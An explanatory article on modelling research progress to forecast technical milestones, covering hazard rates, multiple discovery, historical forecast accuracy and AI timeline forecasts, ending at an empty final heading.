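# Modelling a field's research progress to forecast when technical milestones are reached

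## What a forecast of a technical milestone has to contain

Technological forecasting estimates when people will first achieve something, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, a battery that stores twice the energy per kilogram, or a computer program that does an engineer's job. Governments, companies and research funders use these estimates to decide what to prepare for and how soon. The simplest method is to ask an expert, but many separate groups usually work on a hard goal at the same time, and the date depends on how many people they have in total, what equipment they have, how much of their work overlaps, and how far they still have to go. Modelling a field's research progress means estimating those quantities and working out a range of dates from them.

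### The milestone and its wording

A milestone is a technical goal defined tightly enough that people could agree on the date someone reached it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, looks like an easy case because a proof either exists or does not. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof, meaning that software had checked every step, on 20 November 2026. Anyone who had forecast "a verified proof" can now compare their forecast with that date.

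A forecast has to specify whether it means the proof of a result or the award of a prize for it, because the two can be years apart. A forecast of "the award of the million-dollar prize" has not yet come true. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers that sum for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which it chose in 2000. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will not consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. The prize can therefore be awarded in late 2028 at the earliest. The gap was longer for the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, and the Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) announced his prize about seven years later, on 18 March 2010.

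The gaps are much larger in forecasts about AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the pooled answers didn't reach 50% until 2116. The questions leading up to the two wordings also differed, so the change from "task" to "occupation" may not explain the whole gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces much of the apparent disagreement about AI dates to definitions, but adds that people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often disagree.

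Some popular targets, most obviously artificial general intelligence (AGI), are too vague to count as milestones. AGI means roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* had already argued that current systems qualify, though he would set the bar higher. He compares reaching AGI to hiking up into a cloud, where the hikers can all agree afterwards that they were inside it but can't name the minute they entered.

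Forecasters sometimes make a milestone more precise by defining it in terms of a choice someone would make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is more precise than "AGI", but no company ever has to make that choice, so someone would still have to estimate when the milestone was reached.

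A forecast also has to include the conditions it depends on. In the same update, the three forecasters admit that they had been unclear about whether they were predicting what will actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed the work down. They chose the second, so their dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a long government-imposed pause delayed the milestone, the forecast would not be wrong.

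### A spread of dates

A full forecast gives a probability for each year, including the late ones, and for the milestone never being reached if that is possible, because a single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Readers can add up the probabilities from the earliest year onwards to find when the total passes any level they care about.

Ord's essay includes a good case. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with a reputation for early dates, published his distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The main readings were these:

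| Reading | Chance that AI gets there by then | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 10% | 2027 |
| Most likely single year | 27% | 2028 |
| Median | 50% | 2030 |
| 90% date | 90% | some time after 2050 |

The median is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The true date has an 80% chance of falling between the 10% and 90% dates, which here are more than two decades apart. The most likely single year comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of later years, each with a small probability, that together outweigh the peak. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he also thought there was a 73% chance that the milestone would come later.

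The spread matters for planning. Ord divides the same distribution by US presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms. An official who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

Confusing the peak with the median can also lead to misleading news reports. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, when 2027 was their most likely year. In January 2026 several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, compared that year with later dates that were medians or came from a model run with median inputs, and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project called the comparison invalid in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but from 2028 to December 2030.

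A forecast also needs the date it was made. By 10 November 2026, when the table above was less than a year old, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, had given chances of between 35% and 65% that much the same milestone would arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

### Hazard rates and base rates

One simple way to produce a whole distribution is to start from a hazard rate, the chance that the field reaches the milestone in the next period, given that it has not reached it yet. Suppose a conjecture has a constant hazard rate of 1% a year. Every January there is then a one-in-a-hundred chance that a proof appears by December, however long the problem has been open. The chance that it is still open after one year is 0.99, after two years 0.99 × 0.99, and after $t$ years $0.99^t$. The median wait is the $t$ at which this falls to one half:

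$$0.99^t = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69 \text{ years}$$

The same formula puts the 10% date in the 11th year and the 90% date in the 230th. The most likely single year is the first, because a proof in any later year requires that none was found earlier. So a forecaster could correctly call next year the most likely year for a proof while putting the 50% date in the 69th year.

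If the hazard rate instead starts at 1% and doubles every ten years, as it might if the field were growing or its tools were improving, the median wait drops from 69 years to 26. The rising rate mostly shortens the long tail: the 10% date only moves from the 11th year to the 9th, while the 90% date moves from the 230th year to the 41st. Two people who agree about next year can therefore disagree by decades about the median if only one of them expects research to speed up.

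The usual starting point for the number is a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, people reached similar goals in the past. For example, before September 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems, as the Free Press Journal's *What Is the Navier-Stokes Problem* noted at the time. Counting one "problem-year" for each year that each problem stayed open gives about 160 problem-years and one success. The hazard rate is therefore roughly 0.6% a year for each problem, and the median wait is about 110 years.

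Then, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and in November Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. At a steady 0.6% a year, the chance that two of the six remaining problems would be solved within three months was well below one in ten thousand. That calculation was correct, but it relied on a count of calendar years, which doesn't include how much work is done each year, or who or what does it.

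### From people and equipment to a date

Research effort is the total amount of labour, money, equipment and computing power that goes into research on a goal in a given period. To see how to get from research effort to a date, suppose 1,000 people with similar laboratories work on batteries, and the milestone is a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's best.

Some teams unknowingly repeat each other's experiments, so the 1,000 get as much done as 700 perfectly coordinated people would. The 700 is the effective research effort. Suppose also that, in recent years, every 100 effective researchers have raised energy storage by 1% a year. This ratio is the field's research productivity, its progress per unit of research effort. With 700 effective researchers the technology improves by 7% a year, and at that pace it doubles in a little over ten years. The chain runs as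 follows:

people and equipment → effective effort → progress → distance to the target → date

A mistake at any link changes the forecast date. If duplication is worse than the forecaster thought and effective effort is only 500, progress falls to 5% a year and the doubling takes 14 years. If the easy improvements run out and research productivity drops by 5% every year, the doubling again takes about 14 years, even with an effective effort of 700. If the battery has to store four times as much energy instead of twice, it takes just over 20 years at the original 7% a year. More staff or better tools would bring the date forward. A research production equation is a formula for how effective effort turns into progress, and it can include the tendency of improvements to get harder.

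The spread of dates comes from uncertainty about the value at each link in the chain. A forecaster can write down a plausible range for each value, have a computer draw from those ranges thousands of times, and calculate a date for every draw. The 10%, median and 90% dates are percentiles of the results. The AI Futures Project's forecasters warn that setting every input to its median and calculating once sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of the full set of runs.

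A conjecture is harder to forecast this way because it has no equivalent of energy per kilogram, and mathematicians can rarely say that they are 60% of the way to a proof. The forecast then uses a hazard rate, the chance of a proof in each year if none has been found yet, instead of a distance to the target. Extra effort raises that chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Tom Davidson's model of this kind for AGI, says one reason to use the method is that it avoids any claim about what fraction of the research is complete. The guide advises against the method where people know that fraction.

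### Opinions, pools of opinions and models of the work

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. Both dates appear in Forethought's essay, and each is one expert's opinion. Either man may know things that outsiders don't, but outsiders who have only the date can't tell which facts it is based on or which new facts should change it.

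A pool combines many such opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened in April 2026. Respondents estimated when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Pooling reduces the effect of any one person's quirks, but it does much less to correct a mistake that most of the group shares. It also measures what many people believe, not what they are doing.

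A model of the research process calculates the milestone date from the researchers, their equipment and their results. Its main advantage is that critics can dispute one assumption at a time, such as the amount of duplicated work, and see how far the forecast date moves. It can still be badly wrong, because whoever chose the equation may have left out the factor that turns out to matter most.

Forecasters use their own judgment both in choosing a model's inputs and in deciding whether to accept its output. One input to the August 2026 model by Lifland and colleagues is how long the extra speed that programmers gain from AI takes to double. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five, partly in deference to two colleagues who thought it was longer. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035.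 Brendan Halstead thought that was too confident and published 60% and 80% as his own forecast.

So a date "from a model" may be the raw output or the modeller's adjusted view, and the two can be years apart. In April 2025 an earlier model from the same group forecast a superhuman AI programmer for December 2028. Eli Lifland did not fully trust it and gave 2030 as his own median. In August 2026 he still thought his adjustment had been right. By November he and his colleagues expected a more demanding milestone, AI that could replace a company's entire research staff, to arrive in 2027.

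## Why a field's prospects differ from those of any one researcher

A field reaches a milestone when its first group succeeds, even if every other group fails, so the field's waiting time is the shortest of its groups' waiting times. A researcher can be right to expect to need decades for a result that another group in the field will reach next year.

### The first success among many

Suppose 100 groups are working on a problem, and each has a 1% chance of solving it this year. Suppose too that their chances are independent, so that one group's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The field fails only if all 100 groups fail, which means its chance of success is

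$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Suppose 100 groups work independently on a problem, and each has a 1% chance of solving it in a given year. At least one group will probably succeed within the year, even though any particular group almost certainly won't. If the odds stay the same, the median wait for a solution is 69 years for one group working alone, but about eight months for the first success among all 100.

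Real groups differ in strength. A group with a 20% chance adds as much as 22 groups with 1% each, so a simple count of groups can mislead. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) similarly described a great scientist as worth a considerable number of less gifted ones, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. He also recognised that this calculation is hard to apply to a real field, because historians usually know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

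Merton was arguing against funders who wanted to stamp out "wasteful duplication" by paying only one group, or very few, to work on each problem. In the example above, that policy would cut the chance of a solution this year from 63% to 1%. He accepted that duplication may be a waste on routine problems, which yield to anyone who works on them seriously. (Duplicated work does have a cost on hard problems as well, and research production equations include an exponent for it.)

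### Obstacles that every group shares

The 63% figure depends heavily on assuming that groups are independent. Groups in the same field read the same papers and use the same methods, so they may all be stuck for the same reason.

Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can solve the problem with the ideas now available. If it is solvable, each of the 100 groups has a 2% chance this year. Any one group's overall chance is still 1%, half of 2%, so a forecaster who asked each group only about its own prospects would get the same answers as before. But the field's chance is now

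$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.98^{100}) \approx 0.43$$

The gap between 63% and 43% is fairly modest, but it grows quickly once the groups start to fail. If the problem is solvable, there is only a 13% chance that all 100 groups fail in a year. If it is not solvable, they are certain to fail. One year without a solution therefore lowers the probability that the problem is solvable from 50% to 12%. The field's chance of success in the following year changes like this:

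| Years of failure so far | Independent groups | Even chance of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% |
| One | 63% | 10% |
| Two | 63% | 1.5% |

Failure by a large, capable field is strong evidence of a shared obstacle, but failure by a handful of people is not. If only ten groups had tried for a year and failed, the probability that the problem was solvable would have dropped from 50% to 45%.

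A single idea can remove an obstacle that has held up several researchers. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) collects cases in which an "unlocking idea" did this. One concerns how close together primes continue to appear among ever larger numbers. After almost twenty years of stalemate, Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım made a breakthrough in 2005, and in 2013 Zhang and Maynard independently made major advances that built on it. In another case, three independent proofs of a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops appeared around 2003, all relying on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had completed in 1987.

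These examples should make a forecaster cautious about relying on past failures. The years before an unlocking idea are poor evidence about the years after it, because the idea raises everyone's chances together. The rise can also take a long time to show, as it did for the primes (eight years) and the loops (about sixteen). Two mathematicians separately proved van der Waerden's 1926 conjecture around 1980, both using an inequality from geometry that had been in print for more than forty years without anyone thinking to apply it to the problem.

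### What one researcher cannot see

A researcher knows their own approach in detail, but the first success may come from a group whose progress they know nothing about. The best data on this come from structural biology, where scientists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each finished structure in an archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it hidden until publication two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive's dates to reconstruct races in which the teams probably did not know how far their rivals had got.

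In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data on a protein complex in February 2012. A team at the University of California, Irvine, collected its own seven months later but deposited a finished structure first, on 27 March 2013. Leiden deposited a nearly identical one a week later and learned of the Irvine result only while its own paper was under review. At the end of March, a well-informed member of the Leiden team could have forecast that the field would have this structure within days, when the field already had it.

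Scientists in this field know they have rivals, and they overestimate the danger of being beaten. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who on average estimated a 27% chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it. The archive's records show a rate of 3%. Their difficulty is that they can't see how far along their rivals are.

Useful tools can also come from places where a researcher has no contacts. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy retells a story from 1990 about Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician. A problem had stumped Diaconis for twenty years, and he had asked everyone in America he thought might know how to solve it. When the Iron Curtain came down, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people there had done a great deal of work on such problems, which a poll of American experts in 1989 would have missed.

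Groups that lose contact also tend to work on different topics. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists on each side off from their enemies' journals. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers and found that the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. This improves the field's prospects because the groups are less likely to get stuck on the same obstacle, but each group also knows less about what the others might achieve.

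Newcomers are the hardest to allow for because they are not yet in the field when the forecaster asks. In 1907 an Italian entomologist, Alfredo Andreini, worked out a classification of tiling patterns that Kepler had found in 1619 and a Scottish mathematician had published in 1905. Whitty suggests that interest in such patterns may have come from several sciences, including biology. A forecaster trying to find out in 1900 who might solve the problem would have been unlikely to ask an entomologist.

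### How often separate groups reach the same result

Simultaneous discovery is the main evidence that discoveries don't each depend on one exceptional person. If they did, adding more groups would hardly help, and the field's chance of success would be the same as that person's. The usual example is the telephone. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) recounts that the US Patent Office received papers from both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray on 14 February 1876. If Bell had given up that winter, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time.

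In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 parallel discoveries. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for ones made between 1420 and 1901, according to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010). Merton's 1961 collection had 264 cases. He argued that any discovery could be made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later spent a decade building a list of 1,434.

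Merton and Simonton both compared their lists with a chance model. If many people each have a small chance of making a discovery, and $\mu$ is the average number who succeed, then the chance that exactly $k$ people succeed follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

If 100 groups each have a 1% chance of success, $\mu$ is 1. The formula gives a 37% chance that nobody succeeds, 37% that exactly one group does, and 26% that two or more do. About 42% of the discoveries made would then have more than one discoverer, so simultaneous discovery can be common even when a discovery is far from inevitable. For the chance that nobody succeeds to fall below 1%, $\mu$ has to be about 5, and then almost every discovery would have several discoverers. Simonton argued in a 2004 book that chance combinations of ideas are the primary cause of scientific creativity, and that genius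 and the spirit of the times help or limit the process.

The Poisson curve does not fit the records well. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, checked Merton's list, Simonton's list, the protein archive and a new set of highly cited papers. All four had a long tail, with more discoveries that had many discoverers than the curve predicts. The method for the new set is loose, because it counts papers as the same discovery if they displaced the same earlier paper in later citations, but the older, hand-compiled lists have the long tail too. Shared obstacles would produce this pattern, because removing one lets several groups make the same discovery. So would uneven attention, with many researchers working on some problems and hardly any on others.

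A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, as Clancy points out, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. To get a rate, someone has to start from a full set of projects or inventions and look for the multiples in it. Clancy gathers several attempts. The writer Brian Potter made another in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, a 2025 essay. He took about 190 major inventions from Wikipedia's timeline for the years 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each. The results differ enormously:

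| Evidence | Full set | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's 1966 survey, as Clancy reads it | Current projects of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | 67,297 protein projects, 1999–2017 | 5% |
| US patent disputes, as Clancy reads them | 6.3 million successful applications | About 0.02% at most |
| Potter | About 190 major inventions | 38% |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. Hill and Stein count a race only if the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. This definition gives 1,611 races but leaves out every team still in the laboratory at that point, so 5% understates the share of projects that had rivals. Potter's 38% represents 72 inventions with several successes or near-successes. If he includes serious attempts that failed and workable designs that nobody built, the figure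 rises to 105 inventions, or 55%.

Most of the difference, though, probably comes from how important the problem is. Hill and Stein used facts available before anyone started work to estimate how many citations each protein structure would attract, and found that the more promising structures drew far more groups. The most popular cluster of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Clancy calculates that if other people have a 2% to 3% chance each year of making a discovery that its first discoverer has abandoned, it is more likely than not that nobody will make it in the next twenty years. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody does falls to 12%.

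People mostly forecast milestones that they already know to be important, so rates closer to Potter's are a better guide. They still overstate a field's prospects, because his list includes only completed inventions and omits machines that many people tried to build and nobody could. He also had to judge which efforts were independent. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. His success is therefore poor evidence that the world would have had vulcanised rubber without Goodyear.

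### Rutherford, Wright and Fermi

Three stories about physicists and engineers often come up as proof that experts cannot see a breakthrough coming, even in their own field.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a physicist new to the nuclear field, read a newspaper report of the speech. By his own later account, it annoyed him into thinking about the problem, and that autumn he conceived the chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. Rutherford was right that the methods he had in mind used more energy than they produced, but he was wrong to treat them as the only possible methods. Szilard had no working method either when he applied for a patent in 1934, because he didn't know which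 element would sustain the reaction. Nobody in the field knew until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938.

In a 1908 speech to a French flying club, Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. When Wilbur made the prediction, their latest glider had produced much less lift than the published tables led them to expect. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured wing shapes themselves. Wilbur had misjudged what his own team was about to learn. A list of competitors would not have done much to correct his forecast, since Samuel Langley, their best-funded American rival, crashed his machine into the Potomac nine days before they flew.

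In early 1939, Enrico Fermi called a uranium chain reaction a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent, according to Leo Szilard. By March, groups in Paris and New York had separately found that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. In Chicago in December 1942, Fermi ran the first controlled chain reaction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used the Wright and Fermi stories in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that major technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists at the centre of the work. He wrote that Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. That is a fair conversion of Fermi's "ten per cent", but it makes the forecast sound worse than it was. Things with a 10% chance happen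 one time in ten, so a single case can't show that Fermi should have given a higher probability.

One objection is that people remember these stories because the experts were wrong. Suppose experts gave each of 1,000 possible breakthroughs a 10% chance, and their probabilities were exactly right. About 100 would still happen, and each would produce a story about a famous scientist who had called it unlikely. Few people would retell the other 900. Plenty of predictions have also been too optimistic. One reader replied to the essay on the forum MetaFilter that artificial intelligence had been "ten years away" for longer than they had been alive. Only studies that collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome can measure how accurate experts are.

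The stories are more useful as examples of how an expert's view can go wrong. Rutherford's most clearly shows a field with better prospects than its best-known member could see, because the new approach came from someone outside his circle. But a forecaster who had rejected his opinion and expected atomic power within two or three years would also have been wrong.

### When the insider's forecast should win

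A forecaster can infer much more about a field from an insider's good news than from their bad news. A report that one group is stuck is mainly evidence about that group, since any of the others may still succeed. But if a group has almost finished, the field will reach the milestone no later than that group does, whatever the others are doing. A structural biologist who has just deposited a correct structure knows that the milestone is at most a few months from publication, and no model based on the number of laboratories could give a better forecast.

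By late 1942, Fermi's team had built a series of test piles of graphite and uranium and measured how the neutrons multiplied in each. He calculated that the full-sized pile would sustain a reaction at about its 57th layer, and it did. He could replace his rough 1939 guess with a precise forecast because he now had private data about the pile he was building. Wartime secrecy kept those measurements from outsiders, so someone who still relied on his 1939 estimate, or on a count of the world's physics laboratories, would have been far less well informed.

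The insider's view should also count for more when very few groups can do the work. If the leading group has a 20% chance this year and all the others together have 1%, the field's chance is about 21%, which is close to the leader's own estimate. Whitty argues that this happens in mathematics when a proof needs "big machinery", meaning a large body of difficult theory that few people have mastered. His example is a 1977 conjecture about colouring the edges of networks. Tom Fowler proved it in 1998 as a doctoral student of Robin Thomas, a leading expert in the theory the proof needed. Whitty thinks the chance of someone else proving it in the same year was very remote. A forecaster in 1997 would therefore have learned more from Thomas's opinion than from a survey of the whole subject.

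The same is true when every group depends on a single approach or a single machine. If only one particle collider can reach the energy that an experiment needs, the date depends on when that collider will be ready and how long it will run, which its staff know best. More physicists elsewhere would not bring the result forward. Similarly, if an expert finds a flaw in the only approach, that flaw is an obstacle for every group. The forecaster then has to judge whether it really is the only approach, a judgement Rutherford got wrong.

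In most fields, a forecaster can combine an expert's knowledge with a count of the research groups if they ask the expert for both the chance that the expert's own group succeeds this year and the chance that nobody can succeed with present ideas. Suppose the answers are 5% and 30%, and there are ten similar groups. If the problem is solvable with present ideas, each group's chance is 5% divided by 0.7, or about 7%, and the field's overall chance is 37%. A forecaster who left out the second number and treated the groups as independent would get 40%, which is only slightly higher. After one year of failure, though, the first forecast falls to 28%, while the second stays at 40%.

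## How accurate experts' predicted dates have been

Several researchers have checked old forecasts against what happened. The share they judged right ranges from 14% to 76%, partly because they used very different scoring rules.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst), and counted an item as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% of the items met that standard. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the use of computers in business were among the highest-rated items, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest.

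Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which could mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, supports this reading with a second list from the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations on which Kahn and Wiener would have accepted even bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered everything on the main list more likely than that, they gave each item more than an 83% chance and were badly overconfident.

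The judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, but no more than 50% in any other field. Albright attributes this to computing already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. The accuracy of older forecasts also varied by field. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions that Americans had made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, Wise judged 18% of the housing predictions right, compared with 78% in the best of his 18 fields. Wise also found that specialists in a technology were no better than other people at predicting its future.

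A forecaster can't learn much about dates from Albright's figure, because an innovation that arrived in 1970 counted as much as one that arrived in 1999.

### Scoring the date itself

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test, in which the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Just under 40% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead. The paper concludes that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when, because forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that happened at all, while those based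 on numerical data had the most accurate dates.

That sample contained 310 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger study that Carie Mullins, one of the four authors, completed for the US Defense Department in 2012. The team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Short-range forecasts again did better than long-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

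Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then applied the 30% rule to 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and they covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The results for the five main methods were:

| Method | Forecasts | Right within 30% | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
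| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Trends described in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

This time expert opinion came last on both measures, so the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen was not repeated. But this is a weak test of expert opinion, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single report that Gordon and Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. The wording of some forecasts also made them hard to score. Gordon and Helmer predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They also expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, a weapon of that kind, had existed since 1942.

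The other rows have a similar weakness. All the trends described in words came from one NASA report, and half of the numerical trends came from a United Nations projection of urban and rural population. Population is easier to forecast than most technology, because many of the people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born. The table therefore compares reports and subjects as much as methods.

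Mullins concluded that every method beat random guessing, although the expert forecasts were right 17% of the time and he estimated that guessing would be right 21% of the time. He tested whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, and counted a method as better if it was not. The 21% is debatable, because it assumes that guesses are spread evenly over 36 years and events evenly over 59. Luke Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he did not find this baseline convincing. He thought it was hard to learn much from studies of this kind, because the original forecasters rarely gave probabilities and nobody had recorded what a simpler method would have predicted at the time.

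The success rate hardly changed with the length of the forecast. It was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. However, the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. If the same share of forecasts falls within a window three times as wide, the errors must be roughly three times as large.

The long-range technology forecasts on their own were right 37% of the time, far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues had found. One likely reason is that Muehlhauser's organisation had picked the reports partly for their analytical rigour. Even at this higher rate, a forecast made in 2026 that something would happen in 2046 would miss the window from 2040 to 2052 almost two times out of three.

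### A military study with a much higher score

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 predictions about the year 2020 from the work of five authors, one of whom had written a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each prediction had come true and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, and Kott and Perconti concluded that long-term technology forecasts can be quite accurate.

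However, Kott and Perconti's rules were more generous than those of Fye and colleagues. One fully tested system anywhere in the world was enough for full marks, however early it had appeared. If someone had predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would have given the prediction full marks. Fye and colleagues would have counted it as correct only if the weapon had appeared between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti's list also included predictions that something would *not* be available, such as laser weapons on vehicles or aircraft. But they removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made the forecasts harder to satisfy.

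These rules applied to every prediction on the list, so the difference between fields doesn't depend on them. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other information systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a gap in the same direction for forecasts made a generation earlier, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. An expert's date for a computing milestone is probably more reliable than one for a new engine or material.

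### Predictions of human-level AI

Most predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so researchers have mainly compared the predictions with each other. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them and concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which, if true, would mean that knowing about AI doesn't help in forecasting it.

Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. The data had no column for whether someone was an expert. The 62 "expert" predictions were those labelled "expert authority", which meant that the person had relied on an expert's intuition, their own or someone else's, rather than a model or an argument. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that the false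 conclusion came from a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. He pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
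| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The differences don't show which group is right. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so the researchers in the first row may have entered the field because they already expected AGI soon, rather than coming to expect it from what they learned there.

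AI Impacts, Grace's organisation, also removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries from the data, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions that were left. The date a prediction was made had almost no correlation (0.13) with how far ahead the predicted date was. If forecasters had kept predicting the same date, that gap should have shrunk by about a year each year. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so this is only weak evidence that forecasters kept pushing the date back.

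### What averaging can and cannot correct

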